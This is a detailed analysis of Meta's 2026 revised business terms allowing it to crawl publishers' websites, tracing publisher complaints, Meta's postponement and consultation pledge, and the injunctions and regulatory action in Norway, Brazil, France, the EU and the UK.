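The European Commission has shown this year that it can act faster against Meta. On June 9, 2026, it ordered Meta to restore rival AI chatbots' access to WhatsApp until the Commission finished an antitrust investigation (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). That dispute also began when Meta changed its terms for businesses. Meta first banned the chatbots, then offered to let them back for a fee that the Commission considered too high for competitors to afford. Meta said it would appeal.

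The Commission can make such an order only if it sees a risk of serious and irreparable harm. In the full decision, published in October, it found that Meta's conduct threatened to damage the market for AI assistants irreparably, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Publishers could make a similar argument about AI training because training is hard to reverse. But in the WhatsApp case the chatbot companies had already lost their access, whereas the revised terms have never taken effect. The publishers would also need to show that Meta still meant to train on their articles after amending the clause.

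The Commission's case against Google is a closer parallel. In December 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers by using their articles in AI answers without paying them properly or letting them refuse and still keep their place in search results. A decision against Google would help the complaint about Meta considerably, but the Commission would still have to establish that publishers depend on Facebook roughly as they depend on Google Search.

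## From the letter to the pledge

Meta changed course twice in the week after Coffey wrote to Zuckerberg. It postponed the revised terms on October 23 and promised on October 28 to consult the industry. Her letter may not have caused both changes, because many others were also pressing Meta that week, some with far more power over the company than a trade group has.

### Who had complained by October 22

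The campaign against the terms was a week old when Coffey wrote to Zuckerberg. Tameez lists an October 21 Nieman Lab report that British politicians and German publishers had called on regulators to pause the terms before October 30.

The Movement for an Open Web's complaints to the European Commission and the CMA became public on the same day as Coffey's letter. The News International's *Meta faces pressure as publishers and advertisers urge EU, UK to suspend* (2026) appeared at about 11 a.m. Washington time. A British minister later told the House of Lords that the Commission had received a formal competition complaint that day, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026).

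WAN-IFRA, the World Association of News Publishers, also wrote to Meta on October 22. It has more than 20,000 members across 120 countries, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publisher groups challenge Meta scraping terms ahead of Oct. 30 deadline*. It addressed its letter to Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, and, like the Alliance, wanted Meta to act before October 30.

By October 26, the European Publishers Council, German publishers' groups and several pan-European press organisations had also contacted regulators. The media centre of the Open Markets Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against monopolies, had urged regulators to act. European publishers sent the Commission a joint letter citing the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that puts special duties on the largest online platforms. The Commission can enforce the law against Meta without first proving that the company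 dominates a market, which makes it a useful alternative to an ordinary antitrust case.

The CMA said it had also held "urgent discussions" with Meta and would keep scrutinising the terms, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback*. It did not date the discussions, but its remark appeared alongside reactions to the postponement, so at least some probably took place before Meta moved the date.

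### The postponement

Meta announced the delay on Friday, October 23, in an email to Reuters. A spokesperson wrote that Meta was moving the date to November 20 to allow more time "to explain to our partners and stakeholders what's changing and what's not". Rijo (2026) notes in *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* that Reuters published its story at 3:37 p.m. in Brussels (6:37 a.m. at Meta's headquarters in California), under the byline of its Brussels correspondent.

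In its explanation, Meta treated the dispute as a misunderstanding, which would give it no reason to rewrite the terms. Nieman Lab found that only the date had changed. The spokesperson promised to explain that publishers could still use robots.txt, but the terms did not mention it. Hours after the announcement, Meta's British preview page still gave the old date of October 30. That could be an ordinary delay in updating the page, but it would also be consistent with a hurried decision.

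A second Reuters report that day, *Senator says planned Meta commercial terms update could harm US businesses* (Shepardson, 2026), described the delay as giving Meta time to address publishers' and advertisers' concerns. This description is more generous to Meta than the company's own statement, because a company can explain a contract without addressing objections to it.

Meta postponed both the revised Commercial Terms and the revised Self-Serve Ad Terms, which were to include the same wider crawling permission. The spokesperson did not mention the separate terms for product catalogues and AI advertising tools, but Meta could hardly have merged those into the two main contracts while both revisions were on hold.

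The European Commission welcomed the delay and said it would keep monitoring whether Meta complied with EU law. Publishers and their lawyers were much less pleased. Matt Topic, one of the lawyers who had reviewed the terms for Nieman Lab, said publishers "don't need more PR statements or explanations". James Grimmelmann, the Cornell professor, doubted that another three weeks would make Meta's position clearer. Theo Bamber of Britain's News Media Association called the delay "a pause not a solution" and wanted regulators to get clearer public commitments from Meta before November 20.

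Angela Mills Wade, executive director of the European Publishers Council, told Reuters that Meta should not gain "general rights over a publisher's website and archive" just because the publisher has a Page or advertises subscriptions. She said Meta's commitment should require separate permission for any use beyond what is needed to provide the service a publisher has asked for. Under this rule, Meta could still fetch a headline and picture for a link preview, but it would need the publisher's agreement to use the article to develop an unrelated product.

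The delay may also have helped Meta legally. Thomas Höppner, a German competition lawyer, thought Meta's conduct could justify interim measures, but he suggested that the delay could affect how courts judge urgency. A publisher asking for an emergency order on October 24 would have had to explain why it could not wait when the terms were four weeks away instead of six days.

### The senators and the missed deadline

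Later on October 23, after Meta had announced the postponement, Senator Marsha Blackburn released a letter to Zuckerberg with her own objections. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, chairs the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. She complained that Meta was "granting itself sweeping authority to scrape content" from websites linked to business accounts. She acknowledged that Meta had removed the reference to AI training. But the terms still let the company "develop" its business products with what it collected, and did not rule out putting the material into AI systems. She told Meta to withdraw the terms and "come to the table".

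When Reuters asked for comment, Meta pointed to the delay and repeated that the terms applied only to its advertising and business products. It added that content owners could still use robots.txt to signal their preferences, and that the updates "don't give us new rights to supersede such preferences". This was firmer than the assurance reported by Ars Technica that Meta had no plans to use the terms as a reason to ignore robots.txt. Plans can change, but a publisher could quote Meta's public statement of what its contract meant against it in court. However, Meta said only that the updates gave it no new rights, not that it had no existing right to disregard the file.

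This was the closest Meta came to answering Coffey in public by October 26, the deadline she had set. It had addressed robots.txt, one of her main complaints, but only when asked about somebody else's letter. It neither accepted nor refused her demand for withdrawal, and it did not say whether it would hold talks with the Alliance. On the morning of the deadline, Abu-Fadel reported that Coffey was still waiting. "We're going to start having to make some decisions," Coffey had told Digiday, a trade publication that covers media and advertising. Meta had not replied to Digiday by the time its story was published. There is no sign that Meta replied to Coffey publicly later that day.

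By then the deadline had become less urgent. The News/Media Alliance had chosen October 26 because the terms could take effect four days later, and Meta had since postponed them for three more weeks. An Alliance member could reasonably have seen the delay as a partial reply, but Coffey had demanded a withdrawal.

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from Meta's home state of California, intervened next. Nieman Lab reported on October 27 that he had told Meta to scrap the terms, and its headline quoted the phrase "a gross abuse of Meta's power". The two senators could not stop a private contract from taking effect, but they could question Meta's executives in public or propose legislation. Objections from both parties also made it harder for the company to dismiss the matter as partisan.

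### What Stone promised

Meta's Andy Stone posted the pledge on X on October 28. He said that Meta had heard publishers' feedback and cared deeply about its partners. He added that Meta did "not plan to make policy changes" before holding "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders". He expected that the consultation could last beyond November 20, "in which case we'd delay implementation of the updated terms".

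The promise to consult was loosely worded. "Do not plan to" describes an intention, which Meta could revise. "Policy changes" is also odd. Stone was plainly talking about the updated terms, but Meta had insisted for two weeks that the update would not change how it used crawlers, so it could in theory have introduced the terms and maintained that its policy had not changed. A publisher's lawyer would have preferred Stone to say that the terms would not take effect until the consultation was over.

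Stone said that the consultation could run past November 20 and that Meta would delay the terms if it did. Meta could still have finished its talks by November 19 and let the terms take effect the next day without contradicting the post. Bell (2026), in *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows*, accordingly described Meta as considering a delay. Meta paused the terms outright eight days later.

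Stone did not offer to withdraw the terms, which was Coffey's first demand. He also did not say that Meta needed publishers' agreement, so Meta could consult trade groups and still reject everything they said. He did not mention paying for the content Meta might collect, or letting publishers have a Facebook Page without accepting the crawling.

EconoTimes noted that Meta had not named the groups it would consult. "Industry groups and leaders" might include the Alliance, but it might equally mean advertising bodies or the executives of a few large publishers that already sell Meta their articles. A small newspaper could not tell from the post whether anyone would ask for its opinion.

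Even so, Meta had shifted its position. On October 23 it wanted time to explain the terms to publishers, but five days later it promised to hear from them before making changes. Publishers could now hold the company to that promise. If Meta had introduced the same terms on November 20 after a couple of meetings, they could have cited Stone's words in complaints to regulators.

### Whether the Oslo order came first

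On the day Stone posted the pledge, a Norwegian court temporarily barred Meta from applying the revised terms. If the order had come first, the pledge might have been partly a response to it.

Tameez places the Norwegian order after the pledge, writing that courts in Norway and Brazil had issued injunctions "since then". But that article appeared eight days later and summarised events in both countries in one sentence, so it may not have been precise about the hour. X encodes the time of each post in its identification number, which puts Stone's post at 15:47 UTC, or 4:47 p.m. in Oslo. If the court issued its order during ordinary office hours, it probably did so before the pledge.

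It is unclear whether the court ruled before Meta made its pledge. ABC News dates the court's order to October 28 without giving a time, and EconoTimes reported it together with the pledge late that evening. If the court ruled first, Meta may have had only a few hours to learn of the ruling, decide on a worldwide response and approve the wording. A company can do that in an emergency, but it is at least as likely that Meta was already preparing the pledge. Meta may also have known about the Norwegian case before the ruling, and the risk of losing it could have influenced the company either way.

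### How much to credit the letter

The dates rule out some explanations. An event that came after Meta's decision can't have caused it, although people at Meta may have known it was coming.

| Date | Event | Could it have prompted the postponement? | Could it have prompted the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported October 21 | British politicians and German publishers ask regulators to pause the terms | Yes | Yes |
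| October 22 | The Alliance and WAN-IFRA write to Meta | Yes, but Meta had very little time to react | Yes |
| October 22 | The Movement for an Open Web's complaints become public | Yes | Yes |
| No exact date | The CMA holds urgent discussions with Meta | Probably | Yes |
| October 23 | **Meta postpones the terms** | | Yes, if the reaction showed that a delay was not enough |
| October 23 | Blackburn's letter becomes public | No | Yes |
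| Reported October 27 | Schiff tells Meta to scrap the terms | No | Yes |
| October 28 | The Oslo court bars Meta from applying the terms | No | Uncertain |
| October 28 | **Stone posts the pledge** | | |
| October 30 | The CMA opens its investigation | No | No, though its earlier contacts could have |

Coffey's letter probably had little to do with the postponement. Meta announced the delay early in the morning California time, within about a day of her writing. Postponing two contracts that apply to businesses worldwide would normally require Meta's lawyers, advertising staff and policy staff to agree. They could have done so overnight, but they were more likely discussing a delay before the letter arrived. Meta had already responded to criticism by removing the word "train" on October 16, six days before Coffey wrote.

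The prospect of regulatory action explains the timing better. The Movement for an Open Web had asked two regulators to suspend the terms before October 30, and the CMA was already in contact with Meta. Moving the date removed the most urgent reason for either regulator to step in. Reuters wrote that the decision could "stave off potential regulatory action". Meta also gave the news to a reporter in Brussels, where the Commission is based, but this is weak evidence because companies often send statements to whichever reporter is already asking about the story.

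One objection to this account is that Meta postponed the terms everywhere. If it had been worried only about European regulators, it could have delayed the terms in the EU and the UK and gone ahead in the United States. Meta has treated Europe separately before, for example by launching Threads in the EU five months later than in America. Perhaps American publishers' complaints influenced the decision, or perhaps Meta found it easier to keep one contract for the whole world.

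The letter has a stronger claim to some of the credit for the pledge. Meta had six days to consider it, and Stone offered a limited version of one of the two things Coffey had asked for. He also said Meta had heard publishers' feedback, and did not mention regulators, senators or courts. But "publishers" could refer to WAN-IFRA, the European Publishers Council and dozens of other organisations as much as the Alliance. Meta also had good reason to credit its partners rather than the authorities, since doing so would make it look considerate and avoid implying that the regulators' concerns had merit.

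Coffey may also have influenced Meta through Senator Blackburn. Like Coffey, Blackburn demanded withdrawal and then talks, and complained that deleting "train" had not solved the problem. The Alliance lobbies Congress, so its arguments could easily have reached the senator's staff. But both women could also have drawn on Nieman Lab's reporting, and neither has said that the letter prompted Blackburn to write.

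Some of the pressure on Meta would have been private. Alex Springer, technical lead at the SPUR Coalition, a publishers' group concerned with AI, advised companies to raise the matter with their account managers at Meta. A senior figure in the industry told Digiday that free scraping rights could raise questions about Meta's existing paid deals. A publisher that receives millions of dollars a year from Meta could call an executive there, and such a call might have influenced the company more than an open letter.

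How much Meta wanted the clause also matters. Springer thought it might be "tone-deaf overreach" by the company's advertising business and not a deliberate attempt to take content, though he found it suspicious that the terms came so soon after the release of Muse. If it was overreach, Meta was giving up something it had barely thought about, and moderate pressure would have been enough. If Meta badly wanted the permission for its AI products, changing its mind would have taken much more pressure, and the regulators are more likely to have caused the pledge.

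Meta has never attributed the delay to any one cause. On October 23 it spoke of explaining the terms, on October 28 of publishers' feedback, and in November, when it paused the terms, of taking time "to get this right." The Alliance seems to have added to pressure that would probably have delayed the terms anyway. The letter's particular contribution was to put on record the objections of most of the American daily press, at a time when the formal complaints were coming from Europe.

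### What publishers demanded after the pledge

Publishers kept objecting after the pledge. About five hours after Stone's post, AAP, which represents book, journal and education publishers, called on Meta to drop the terms. Its statement did not mention a consultation, and AAP may have written it before seeing the pledge. AAP's chief executive, Maria Pallante, called the terms "an appalling landgrab". She objected that Meta would take intellectual property unrelated to a publisher's commercial use of Meta's platforms and gain an unfair advantage over its competitors.

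AAP's intervention widened the dispute beyond news. A textbook company with an Instagram account had much the same problem as a newspaper, because the clause would also have covered its website content, which might include sample chapters or teaching materials that it sells to schools.

On October 29, WAN-IFRA wrote again, this time to Zuckerberg himself, and set out what it wanted from the consultation. It had asked Meta a week earlier to suspend or reconsider the terms, but was now taking the consultation seriously and trying to shape its agenda. Katz (2026) reports in *News Publishers Demand Meta Stop Using Their Content Without Permission* that WAN-IFRA's central demand was for publishers to be able to block Meta from collecting their content without losing access to Facebook and Instagram. It also wanted safeguards that publishers could enforce, because a promise to consider their concerns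 would not protect them if Meta decided against them.

Norwegian publishers were even more specific. Randi Øgrey, chief executive of the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, called Meta's assurances insufficient and made three demands, ABC News reported. She said Meta should promise in the terms themselves to respect publishers' objections to scraping. It should use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement. It should also not reduce the visibility of publishers on its platforms if they refuse to sign the new terms.

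The last of these addresses a risk that a simple opt-out would not remove. Meta could let a newspaper refuse crawling and keep its Facebook Page, but then show the newspaper's posts to half as many people. The newspaper would still be formally free to refuse, but it would have a strong reason to allow crawling. It would also struggle to prove what had happened, because Meta decides how widely to show each post and often changes its methods.

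The Movement for an Open Web was more pleased than most, calling Meta's retreat and the CMA's new investigation together a "significant win". But Tim Cowen warned that large technology companies would keep "throwing their weight around" unless regulators quickly made clear that this was unacceptable.

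## What Meta's consultation offers and what the Alliance asked for

Stone promised to consult publishers, but Coffey had asked for more than that. Meta could keep Stone's promise and still introduce the crawling clause unchanged.

### Notice, consultation, negotiation and consent

Under the existing terms, Meta only has to notify businesses of new wording. A company that consults people asks for their views before deciding, but still decides alone. In a negotiation, both sides make offers and nothing changes until both accept. If consent is required, the clause applies to a newspaper only if that newspaper agrees to it, and the newspaper can refuse without losing its Page.

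A trade group could negotiate a clause that some of its members never consented to. If the Alliance persuaded Meta to accept a milder version, and Meta added it to the Commercial Terms for every business, a member that disliked the compromise would still have to accept it or close its Page. But a tick box allowing Meta to crawl a site would give each publisher a real choice, even if Meta wrote it without consulting anyone.

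In its letter, the News/Media Alliance asked for consultation, agreement and consent. Coffey wanted Meta to "hold discussions around future changes", which could mean only consultation. But she expected the discussions to produce commitments in the terms, which would have required Meta's agreement. She also wanted scraping to require publishers' consent through an opt-in.

Stone offered only consultation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports that Meta has since said it will give users its usual advance notice of any new terms and time to review them. Unless Meta adds an opt-in, a publisher that dislikes the final wording will face the same choice as in October.

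Coffey doesn't list payment among the subjects for the talks, although she complains elsewhere in the letter that Meta would take journalism "without compensation". She may have left it out deliberately, because American publishers that set prices together risk breaking antitrust law. It is safer for a trade group to ask for an opt-in and let each publisher set its own price.

### The November pause

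On November 5, Meta removed the online preview of the revised terms and posted a notice on its help pages for businesses. The notice, which Tameez quotes, says the updates to the Commercial Terms, the Self-Serve Ad Terms, the product catalogue terms and the terms for generative AI advertising tools "will not take effect on November 20, 2026". Meta gave no new date and said it would provide a further update when it had more to share.

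Some accounts put the pause eight days earlier. *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely* (Hutchinson, 2026) relies on a Reuters report of October 28, though the article itself says only that Meta "could end up" delaying the terms indefinitely. According to 日本時事新聞, the CMA also says Meta announced on October 28 that it would hold back the terms while it waited to consult industry groups.

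In his October 28 pledge, Stone said Meta would delay the terms if the consultation ran past November 20. He expected that it might, so Reuters and the CMA could reasonably treat the delay as settled. The CMA was in direct contact with Meta and may have heard something firmer than Stone wrote.

November 5 is still the better date for the pause, because until then the preview was online and Meta had not cancelled the November 20 start. A newspaper deciding whether to close its Page in time could not safely have relied on Stone's post.

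Meta paused the terms two days after a Brazilian court ruled against it, and Jornal de Brasília's *Meta suspende novos termos comerciais após críticas da imprensa global* (2026) mentions the ruling alongside the worldwide criticism from publishers. The ruling probably made a pause more attractive because a Norwegian court had already issued a similar order, so Meta would have had to make exceptions in at least two countries on November 20. But the CMA had also just opened its investigation, and Meta did not say why it paused.

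Meta was asking publishers for their views on the wording of a preview it had taken down, so anyone who wanted to comment in detail needed a saved copy.

### Meta's three phases

Hutchinson thought Meta might have to abandon the update to avoid more scrutiny. Instead, Meta announced on November 18 that it would rewrite the terms and described how. 日本時事新聞 gives a full account of the plan.

In the first phase, Meta is collecting publishers' concerns and working out which matter most. It has begun meetings and expects them to continue over the coming months. In the second phase, it will revise the original wording based on what it has heard. In the third, planned for early 2027, it will discuss the new draft with publishers, other interested parties and regulators before bringing it into force. It also intends to write a document explaining the terms. Meta warned that the process could take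 several months, and it set no date for the new terms to take effect.

Stone had promised a "full" consultation without saying what that involves. English courts judge public bodies' consultations by the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case. The body must consult while its plans can still change, explain them well enough for people to respond, allow enough time to do so, and take the responses seriously. These principles don't bind Meta, but they are a fair standard for a company that promises a full consultation.

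Meta does reasonably well on timing. It has put the terms on hold and says it will rewrite them before setting a date. But if "early 2027" means January or February, Meta has only two or three months to consult publishers and rewrite the terms.

Meta's public explanation is much weaker. Meta says it has told the groups it has met how its crawlers work and which products it hopes future changes to the terms will allow. But it did not say in the announcement which clauses it would change or what the October version would have let it do on news sites, so publishers outside the meetings have little to respond to.

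Nobody can judge whether Meta took the answers seriously until the new draft appears. Meta plans to discuss that draft but does not expressly promise to rewrite it again. If publishers object in February that the clause still covers their whole archive, Meta could listen and bring it into force anyway. It would help if Meta published the main objections with its reasons for accepting or rejecting each, as British government departments normally do after a consultation.

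If Meta puts a promise to obey robots.txt in the explanatory document but not in the contract, that promise will be one more policy that Meta can rewrite. A judge might use the document to interpret an unclear clause, but Coffey asked for commitments in the terms themselves.

Newspapers that buy ads from Meta have more reason than other publishers to want a quick consultation, because the Self-Serve Ad Terms that Southern describes still let Meta crawl their sites during the talks. They should also ask Meta to discuss that older permission, since the planned consultation concerns the revised terms.

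### The letter's four subjects

Coffey proposed four subjects for the talks. The table sets each beside Meta's public statements.

| Subject in the letter | What Meta has said in public | What remains unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The specific products and uses for which Meta wants scraped content | The crawling terms "only applied to our ads and business products" | Which products count as business products, whether they include Muse, and whether developing them includes training AI models |
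| An opt-in to scraping, separate from access to Meta's business products | Publishers can block its crawlers with robots.txt | Whether a publisher could refuse the clause and keep its Page, its ads and its normal reach |
| The specific crawlers, fetchers and other bots | Its guide names its five most common crawlers and gives their purposes | Whether the terms would limit Meta and its contractors to crawlers it has named |
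| Respect for robots.txt, registration walls and paywalls | It follows robots.txt as its guide describes, and the updates gave it no new right to override publishers' preferences | Whether the contract will say so, and whether Meta would use test credentials to get past either kind of wall |

The two sides are closest on crawlers. Meta already publishes most of what Coffey wants to know, and it could meet her request by limiting the permission to the crawlers listed in its guide. Meta could still add a crawler by updating the guide, without changing the contract.

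A code drawn up by an office of the Japanese Cabinet offers a possible model. 日本時事新聞 explains that it asks generative AI companies to disclose their crawlers' names and purposes on their own websites. It also asks them to disclose whether they respect paywalls and instructions such as robots.txt. A company that disclosed all this would settle much of Coffey's third and fourth subjects, though only as a matter of policy.

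The groups that have met Meta may know much more than the public does about the products and uses involved. The phrase "advertising and business products" covers both checking whether a shoe is in stock before showing an ad for it and training a model that writes text. A useful answer would name particular tasks. For example, Meta could say that it will do the first of these but not the second.

Meta's offer differs most from the Alliance's request on the opt-in. Meta has repeatedly answered complaints about choice by pointing to robots.txt, which is an opt-out. A publisher that does nothing gets crawled, and many small papers have nobody on staff who would know to edit the file. Under an opt-in, Meta could not take their articles unless they agreed. Robots.txt also doesn't change the permission in the contract.

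Meta has a fair objection to an opt-in for everyone. Most small shops would never respond to the opt-in request, even though many would be glad for Meta to show their current prices. Their ads might get worse because of a dispute that doesn't involve them.

But Meta could avoid this by narrowing the clause. Stone said the company wanted accurate information about products for sale, so it could limit the automatic permission to pages that sell goods and ask for an opt-in for everything else. Nothing would change for shops. Meta could still see a newspaper's subscription prices, but the journalism would be excluded unless the publisher opted in. If Meta refused, publishers would have good reason to doubt Stone's explanation.

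Meta has said least about registration walls and paywalls. Its November 18 statement dealt with robots.txt, which has no rule about logging in. If Meta wants test credentials only to check that its ads link to working pages, it could say so in the clause and rule out copying anything it sees while logged in.

Coffey's list omits the indemnity, which she objects to in a footnote, and the wider rights over material that publishers post to their Pages. Meta says it paused the terms because of concerns about its crawlers, so both problems could easily remain even if the consultation went well on all four of her subjects. The Alliance would do well to add them to the list.

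### Who takes part

Meta says it has begun talking to publishers in various countries and to international trade bodies, but 日本時事新聞 names none of them in its account of the plan, so it is unclear whether the Alliance is included. "International trade bodies" sounds more like WAN-IFRA than the Alliance, which represents American publishers, but some of the Alliance's members could be taking part on their own.

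Which publishers Meta consults could affect the result. A large publisher that Meta already pays for news mainly needs to protect the price of its next deal. A small-town weekly has no such deal and may care more about keeping its Page without having to learn about crawlers. If Meta met only large publishers it already pays, it could conclude that an exception for existing licences would satisfy the industry. The Alliance has both kinds of member, which is a good argument for including it.

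Meta says it has used the meetings to explain its crawlers and its plans and to exchange views. This resembles its position on October 23, when it wanted time to explain the terms. Publishers need the explanation, but it is not evidence that Meta has accepted any of their objections.

Publishers outside the United States did not wait for the outcome of the consultation. Hutchinson reported that in early November the European Publishers Council was considering its next steps. Three Brazilian associations won a court order six days after Stone's pledge, which evidently had not persuaded them to drop their case. It is unclear whether the Alliance regards the three-phase plan as the discussions it asked for.

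### What a public promise is worth

When Meta posted earlier assurances on X about the terms, Heer told readers they could take the company's word "for all the weight that it carries". He was being sarcastic, but a public promise can have legal weight.

Claudia Aceves, the plaintiff in *Aceves v. US Bank* (2011), fell behind on her mortgage and filed for bankruptcy. She said the bank promised to work with her on changing the loan if she did not seek further protection from the bankruptcy court. She agreed, and the bank sold her home without negotiating. The California Court of Appeal allowed her to sue because a promise to negotiate can be enforceable if someone gives something up in reliance on it.

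A publisher would struggle to use the same argument against Meta. The promise has to be clear, but Stone wrote only that Meta did "not plan to" make changes without consulting. The publisher would also have to show that it had relied on his words, perhaps by dropping a lawsuit it was about to file, and was worse off as a result. Even then, it could complain only that Meta had failed to consult.

The stronger pressure on Meta is practical. If Meta restored the October wording without consulting anyone, it would do so during the CMA's investigation and after telling regulators it would show them the new draft. That would be a foolish risk for a clause that Meta says doesn't change its crawling. But the pressure will weaken if the CMA closes its case, and Meta could satisfy the pledge with a consultation that changed very little.

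### The order in Oslo

Publishers in Norway have a court order as well as Meta's promise. Ten media companies, including the newspaper group Schibsted and the broadcasters NRK and TV 2, asked the Oslo District Court for a temporary injunction. Colliander (2026), in *Schibsted och NRK drar Meta inför rätta*, reports that they wanted to stop the terms until a court had ruled on their legality, and that they feared Meta would scrape even paywalled articles.

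MBL, the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association, coordinated the case. Its chair, Lene Eltvik Vindfeld, argued that Meta uses media companies' investments to develop AI services that "compete with them directly", according to Digital Journal's *Norway media take legal action to block Meta from using content* (2026). The court ruled for the companies on October 28, the day after the article appeared.

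The court barred Meta Platforms Ireland, which serves Meta's European users, from implementing the change to its commercial terms until the legality of the change "is finally decided". ABC Nyheter's *Norske medier vant fram med krav mot Meta i retten* (2026) quotes the Norwegian text. Under Norwegian law, a decision is final only when no ordinary appeal remains, so the ban could last for years.

Under Norway's Dispute Act, a company asking for such an order normally has to show that its claim is probably valid and that it needs protection before trial, for example to avoid serious damage. If waiting would be dangerous, the court may grant the order before the company has shown that its claim is probably valid. The speed of the ruling suggests that urgency weighed heavily, so the ruling is weak evidence that the court has reached a considered view that the crawling clause is illegal. If the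 court ruled without a hearing, Meta could ask it to hold one. Meta could also take the case to a higher court. It is unclear whether it has done either.

It is also unclear whom the order protects and which terms it covers. The quoted sentence does not limit the ban to the ten companies, but a civil ruling normally binds only the parties, so a Norwegian magazine that stayed out of the case might not be able to enforce it. The sentence also concerns a change that Meta has since decided to rewrite. If Meta returns in 2027 with a much narrower clause, it could argue that the order does not cover the new clause, and the companies might have to go back to court.

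### The order in São Paulo

The Brazilian order is more detailed and gives publishers more. Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem of the 44th Civil Court of São Paulo granted it on November 3 to three associations representing newspapers (ANJ), broadcasters (ABERT) and magazines (ANER). Gama (2026) describes the ruling in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, written for ANJ, so the account comes from the winning side.

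Dezem suspended part of the revised terms and barred Meta from collecting or using content from the associations' members without authorisation, including to develop or train AI. He also ordered Meta to keep the members' accounts, pages and tools working normally, and not to block, restrict or punish them for refusing the new conditions. While the order lasts, Brazilian publishers have much of what Coffey asks for under the second subject, because they can refuse crawling and stay on Facebook.

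The judge found signs of copyright infringement and contractual abuse. On copyright, he stressed that anyone who wants to reproduce a protected work or exploit it commercially needs the owner's authorisation. On the contract, *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos* (Pires, 2026) explains that the judge suspended a clause requiring account holders to authorise data collection if they wanted to keep their accounts. The clause was part of an adhesion contract, a standard contract that one side writes and the other can only accept or reject. The objection to the clause is close to the unconscionability argument that American publishers could make in California.

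If Meta disobeys, it must pay 1 million reais a day, up to 100 million. The maximum is very roughly $20 million, which Meta earned from advertising in the United States and Canada in less than four hours in 2022. The fine alone would hardly deter Meta, but Brazilian judges can raise a penalty that proves too small, and few large companies openly defy a court in a country where they do a lot of business.

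The order lasts until the court's final judgment. Under Brazilian procedure, a party has 15 working days from formal notice to appeal against an interim order, so any appeal was probably due by late November or early December. It is unclear whether Meta filed one.

The order forbids unauthorised collection, so Meta might argue that a newspaper that buys ads has already authorised crawling under the Self-Serve Ad Terms. The associations could reply that those terms are an adhesion contract too. The order also protects only the associations' members, so an independent Brazilian news site that belongs to none of the three would have to bring its own case.

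### French and American publishers

France requires more of Meta than consultation. On July 8, 2026, the country's competition authority ordered Meta to negotiate in good faith with publishers and news agencies, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights* (2026). The dispute is about related rights, which entitle press publishers to payment when online services reuse their work. Two French press organisations, APIG and DVP, had accused Meta of trying to impose its own method of calculating the payment.

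The authority specified what information Meta must provide for the talks. It also barred Meta from changing how it displays content from the two organisations' members while the talks continue, and required Meta to report regularly on its compliance. The Autorité de la concurrence (2026) considers that these measures should stay in force until it decides the case, though a change in the law could lead it to reconsider.

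The crawling consultation has no such safeguards. Meta decides what to tell publishers about its products, and nobody has ordered it to report on the talks. Meta has left the old terms in force, which has much the same effect as the French freeze, but it did so voluntarily and can reverse this by giving notice.

The Alliance's members have no comparable order. The Norwegian ban names Meta's Irish company, the Brazilian order protects the members of three Brazilian associations, and the French case concerns French publishers' rights. An American publisher could ask a federal court for a preliminary injunction, but the pause makes that harder. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a party seeking such an order must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. While the revised terms have no wording or date, a judge would probably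 consider the case premature. The publisher would have to wait for Meta to announce new terms and then go to court before they took effect.
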